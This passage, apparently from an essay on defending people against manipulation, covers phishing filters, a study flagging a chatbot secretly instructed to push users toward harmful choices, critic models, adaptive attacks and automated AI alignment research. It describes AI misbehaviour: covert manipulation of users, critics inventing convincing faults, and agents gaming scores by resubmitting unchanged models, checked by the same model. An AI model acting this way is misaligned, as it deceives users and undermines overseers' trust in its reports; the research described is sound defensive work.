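Phishing sites commonly show harmless content to the automated visitors that check for fraud. The largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89 percent of the victims, and some sites stayed online for as long as nine months. These data are seven years old and cover attacks on one company, so the delays may be different now. Even so, a 16-hour delay is very short compared with the years that institutions took to act on patent medicines.

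### Flagging manipulation in a conversation

Email filters can block a message before anyone reads it. But a chatbot's manipulation may be spread over a long and partly useful conversation, so a filter might do better to flag it and let the user decide. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that does this.

The researchers recruited 500 people in the United States and analysed the responses of 488. Participants rated how true they thought eight statements were, then asked a chatbot for advice on a related topic they were unsure about. The chatbot had secret instructions to push them towards something harmful, such as risky investments for a person who asked about managing money. Each participant sent it seven to ten messages.

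After the chatbot's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Small tags then marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could click to see the phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 talked to the same chatbot without the notice or tags.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's aim, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
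| Rise in confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 11.2 points | 10.7 points |
| How biased the advice seemed, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 4.30 | 5.55 |

People's beliefs moved 12 points less with the flags, so the flags changed their judgments as well as their awareness. People with flags were also less inclined to act on the advice, although this effect was smaller than the one on their trust in the chatbot. The researchers didn't observe what people did afterwards. Few participants confronted the chatbot about its motives, and about 40 percent of the messages from people with flags showed no resistance.

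The main limitation is that the flags came from the chatbot's own record, made before each reply, of which tactic it planned to use. The interface displayed that record, but a defender would normally have only the text. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, and their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model that judged the same replies had an agreement of only 0.01 to 0.11 with the researchers, so Smith and colleagues abandoned that approach.

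Everybody in the experiment also talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the warning was always right. The results can't show how often such an interface would raise false alarms about an honest chatbot, or how much good advice people would then reject. No group got the opening notice without the tags, so a general warning might have worked just as well. People who have just learned that a chatbot is manipulative may also not want to admit that it changed their minds.

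### Helping people judge AI answers

Raters could get similar help from a critic model, a language model that points out possible mistakes in another model's answer. The rater still decides, but she has a specific claim to check. This should work best for answers like computer programs, because the critic can suggest a test and the rater can run it.

Suppose a rater judges 1,000 programs, of which 200 are wrong. Without help, she accepts 96 of the wrong ones, about the same rate as in Wen and colleagues' experiment after training. Suppose also that a critic finds a real fault in 70 percent of the wrong programs, and that she always recognises a real fault when shown one. The critic also reports faults that don't exist, which leads her to reject 80 correct programs she would otherwise have accepted.

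| | Wrong programs accepted | Extra correct programs rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| Critic's misses are unrelated to the rater's | 29 | 80 | 109 |
| Critic misses only programs that also fool the rater | 60 | 80 | 140 |

The critic keeps out many bad programs in both cases, but the rater makes more mistakes in total. Whether the critic is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A trial would make this critic look useless if it reported only overall accuracy, or excellent if it reported only the faults the critic found.

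If developers reward the critic whenever raters agree with its criticisms, they are running another automated search on the same raters, and the critic may learn to invent convincing faults. Rewarding it only for faults that a test confirms would avoid this, but many answers have no such test.

### Attackers can search the filter too

An attacker can test messages on a filter as well as on people, and using a filter avoids the risk that people will get tired of the messages or warn their friends. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that most of the published language-model defences they tested failed against attackers who adapted to them. A filter's success against past attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop new ones.

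The operator of a live filter can watch for repeated attempts and change the filter while the search is under way. An exploit also has to get past both the filter and the person, so fewer work than would against either alone. This protection is weakest when the same quality, such as sounding professional, helps an exploit get past both.

### Blind spots in the labels

Filters learn from examples that people have labelled, so they can inherit people's mistakes. These mistakes matter less if they are random. Suppose users receive 1,000 scam messages with a distinctive kind of link and report only a quarter of them, at random. If users report just one in a thousand messages overall, a filter can easily learn that the link is suspicious and block the scams that people missed.

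Now suppose users receive 1,000 messages with a manipulative slant that nobody notices. They all go into the collection labelled as honest, and the filter learns to let them through. Smith and colleagues had trouble agreeing on labels, which suggests that subtle manipulation in conversation may be closer to this second case.

Asking another AI system to check the labels may not help. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do research on making AI safe, the results could contain systematic errors that neither people nor the agents notice, leaving people falsely confident that they have solved the problem. A filter that misses the same exploits as its users could likewise show excellent results while protecting nobody from those exploits.

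One way around this is to label attacks by what happened later. Oest and colleagues matched visits to phishing sites with later fraud on the same victims' accounts, and found that at least 7.42 percent of visitors were later defrauded. A stolen payment shows that an attack worked even if the victim never understood how, but there is no comparable record when someone comes to believe something false.

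### People who seldom see an attack

A good filter leaves people with little practice at spotting attacks. As automation makes attacks rarer, people become more likely to miss the ones that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". The size of this effect in email is still uncertain.

Even a large loss of skill wouldn't cancel the benefit of filtering ordinary attacks. Suppose an office receives 10,000 ordinary attacks a year, plus ten special ones that no filter can stop. Without a filter, staff miss a tenth of both kinds, so 1,000 ordinary attacks and one special attack succeed. A filter then blocks 99.9 percent of the ordinary attacks, but staff become careless and miss half of the attacks that still reach them. The number of successful ordinary attacks falls to five, while the number of successful special attacks rises from one to five.

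The office is much safer unless each special attack does about 250 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That could happen if an ordinary attack wastes a few minutes and a special one empties the company's bank account. An attacker able to design special attacks would benefit from the filter's success against other attackers.

Employers can send fake attacks to keep staff in practice, though the San Diego trial suggests that the accompanying lessons achieve little. Requiring a phone call before large payments is probably better, because it doesn't depend on anyone being suspicious.

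### Who controls the filter

Whoever runs a filter decides what people don't see. Facebook's demotion of clickbait protected readers, but the same power could hide a competitor's advertisements or a political party's messages. Readers rarely notice when a message is hidden, because they don't know what they would have received. A filter that wrongly blocks one honest message in 10,000 could still do great harm if most of the blocked messages came from the same group.

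Email offers some protection against this. Filters usually put suspected spam in a folder where people can find it, companies can switch to another product, and outsiders can test for false alarms, as Virus Bulletin does, counting blocked newsletters separately. A social network that quietly shows a post to fewer people has none of these checks unless its owner or a regulator adds them.

Control is a harder problem for chatbots. The DISARM flags worked because the interface had access to the chatbot's own plan, which normally only the company running the chatbot could provide. A company that profits from steering its users has a reason not to warn them. An outside filter would be more independent, but it would have to work from the text alone, and the researchers' attempt to do that failed. Regulators could require companies to give outside auditors access to more than the text.

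### Can defenders automate their own search?

Defenders can use automated search to find better defences instead of waiting for reports. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults in chatbots, including flattery, deception and claims that a source doesn't support.

Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent proposed a way to retrain a small chatbot, trained it for about 30 minutes and received a score. They repeated this for up to 48 hours and could read about each other's results.

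For each test, the score measured how much of the gap between the original chatbot and a perfect result the training had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents had to improve the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five tests. An agent that closed 90 percent of the gap on one test and 10 percent on another would score 30 percent, rather than the ordinary average of 50 percent. If it made no progress on one of the tests, it would score zero. This rewarded agents for fixing the fault itself rather than doing very well on a single test.

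The top-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents worked with only one test, their methods didn't generalise. This suggests that a defender needs several different examples of a trick before a search can produce a defence against that whole class of tricks.

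The agents also beat experienced human researchers' best ideas on all seven faults where humans had proposed any, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The 28 humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, whereas the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a human researcher $150, so defenders could afford many more attempts by agents.

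A separate check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a lucky score. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, but the agents ran on the same model, so it may have missed tricks that they also missed.

This could help a developer stop its own chatbot from flattering people. After an episode like the GPT-4o update, agents might find a repair within days, provided somebody had built tests for flattery. But the method doesn't make users any harder to fool, and it doesn't protect them from a fraudster who runs a different model and doesn't want to repair it.

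It also works only for faults that somebody has already identified and can measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no target to work towards when a fault is too new or too rare to have a test. They suggest building software that automatically turns a few examples of a new fault into a full test. That would shorten the time between noticing the first case and repairing the fault, but somebody would still have to notice that case.

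Searching for defences that work on people is slower, because each attempt needs human participants. The DISARM study paid 500 people $14 an hour for half an hour, so comparing two versions of one interface cost about $3,500. Trying 150 interfaces that way would cost about $525,000 and expose 75,000 people to manipulation. An attacker who tests on live people faces similar costs but doesn't need anybody's consent. Both sides could test on models of people instead, but they would run the same risk that what works on the model won't work on the public.

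### Which jobs to hand over

Software can take over blocking known tricks and their close variations, because it works faster than warnings and its memory doesn't fade. It can also check things that have a definite answer, such as whether a program passes its tests or a link leads to the real bank. Some of the best protections work without recognising the trick. Bursztein and Oliveira recommend strong two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to open an account.

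People still have to decide what a filter should count as manipulation. Language models struggle to separate spam from valid email partly because some people want newsletters that others consider junk, and a more accurate model wouldn't resolve that disagreement. Somebody also has to review complaints from people whose honest messages were blocked, and that person shouldn't rely on the filter's classification.

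The hardest job to hand over to filters is noticing an exploit that doesn't resemble earlier ones. Software can help by looking for odd patterns, such as many users of one assistant changing their minds in the same direction. But those users may have shifted because the assistant gave them all the same good evidence. To find out, someone would have to check the evidence, compare it with other sources and judge whether the assistant had left out anything important.
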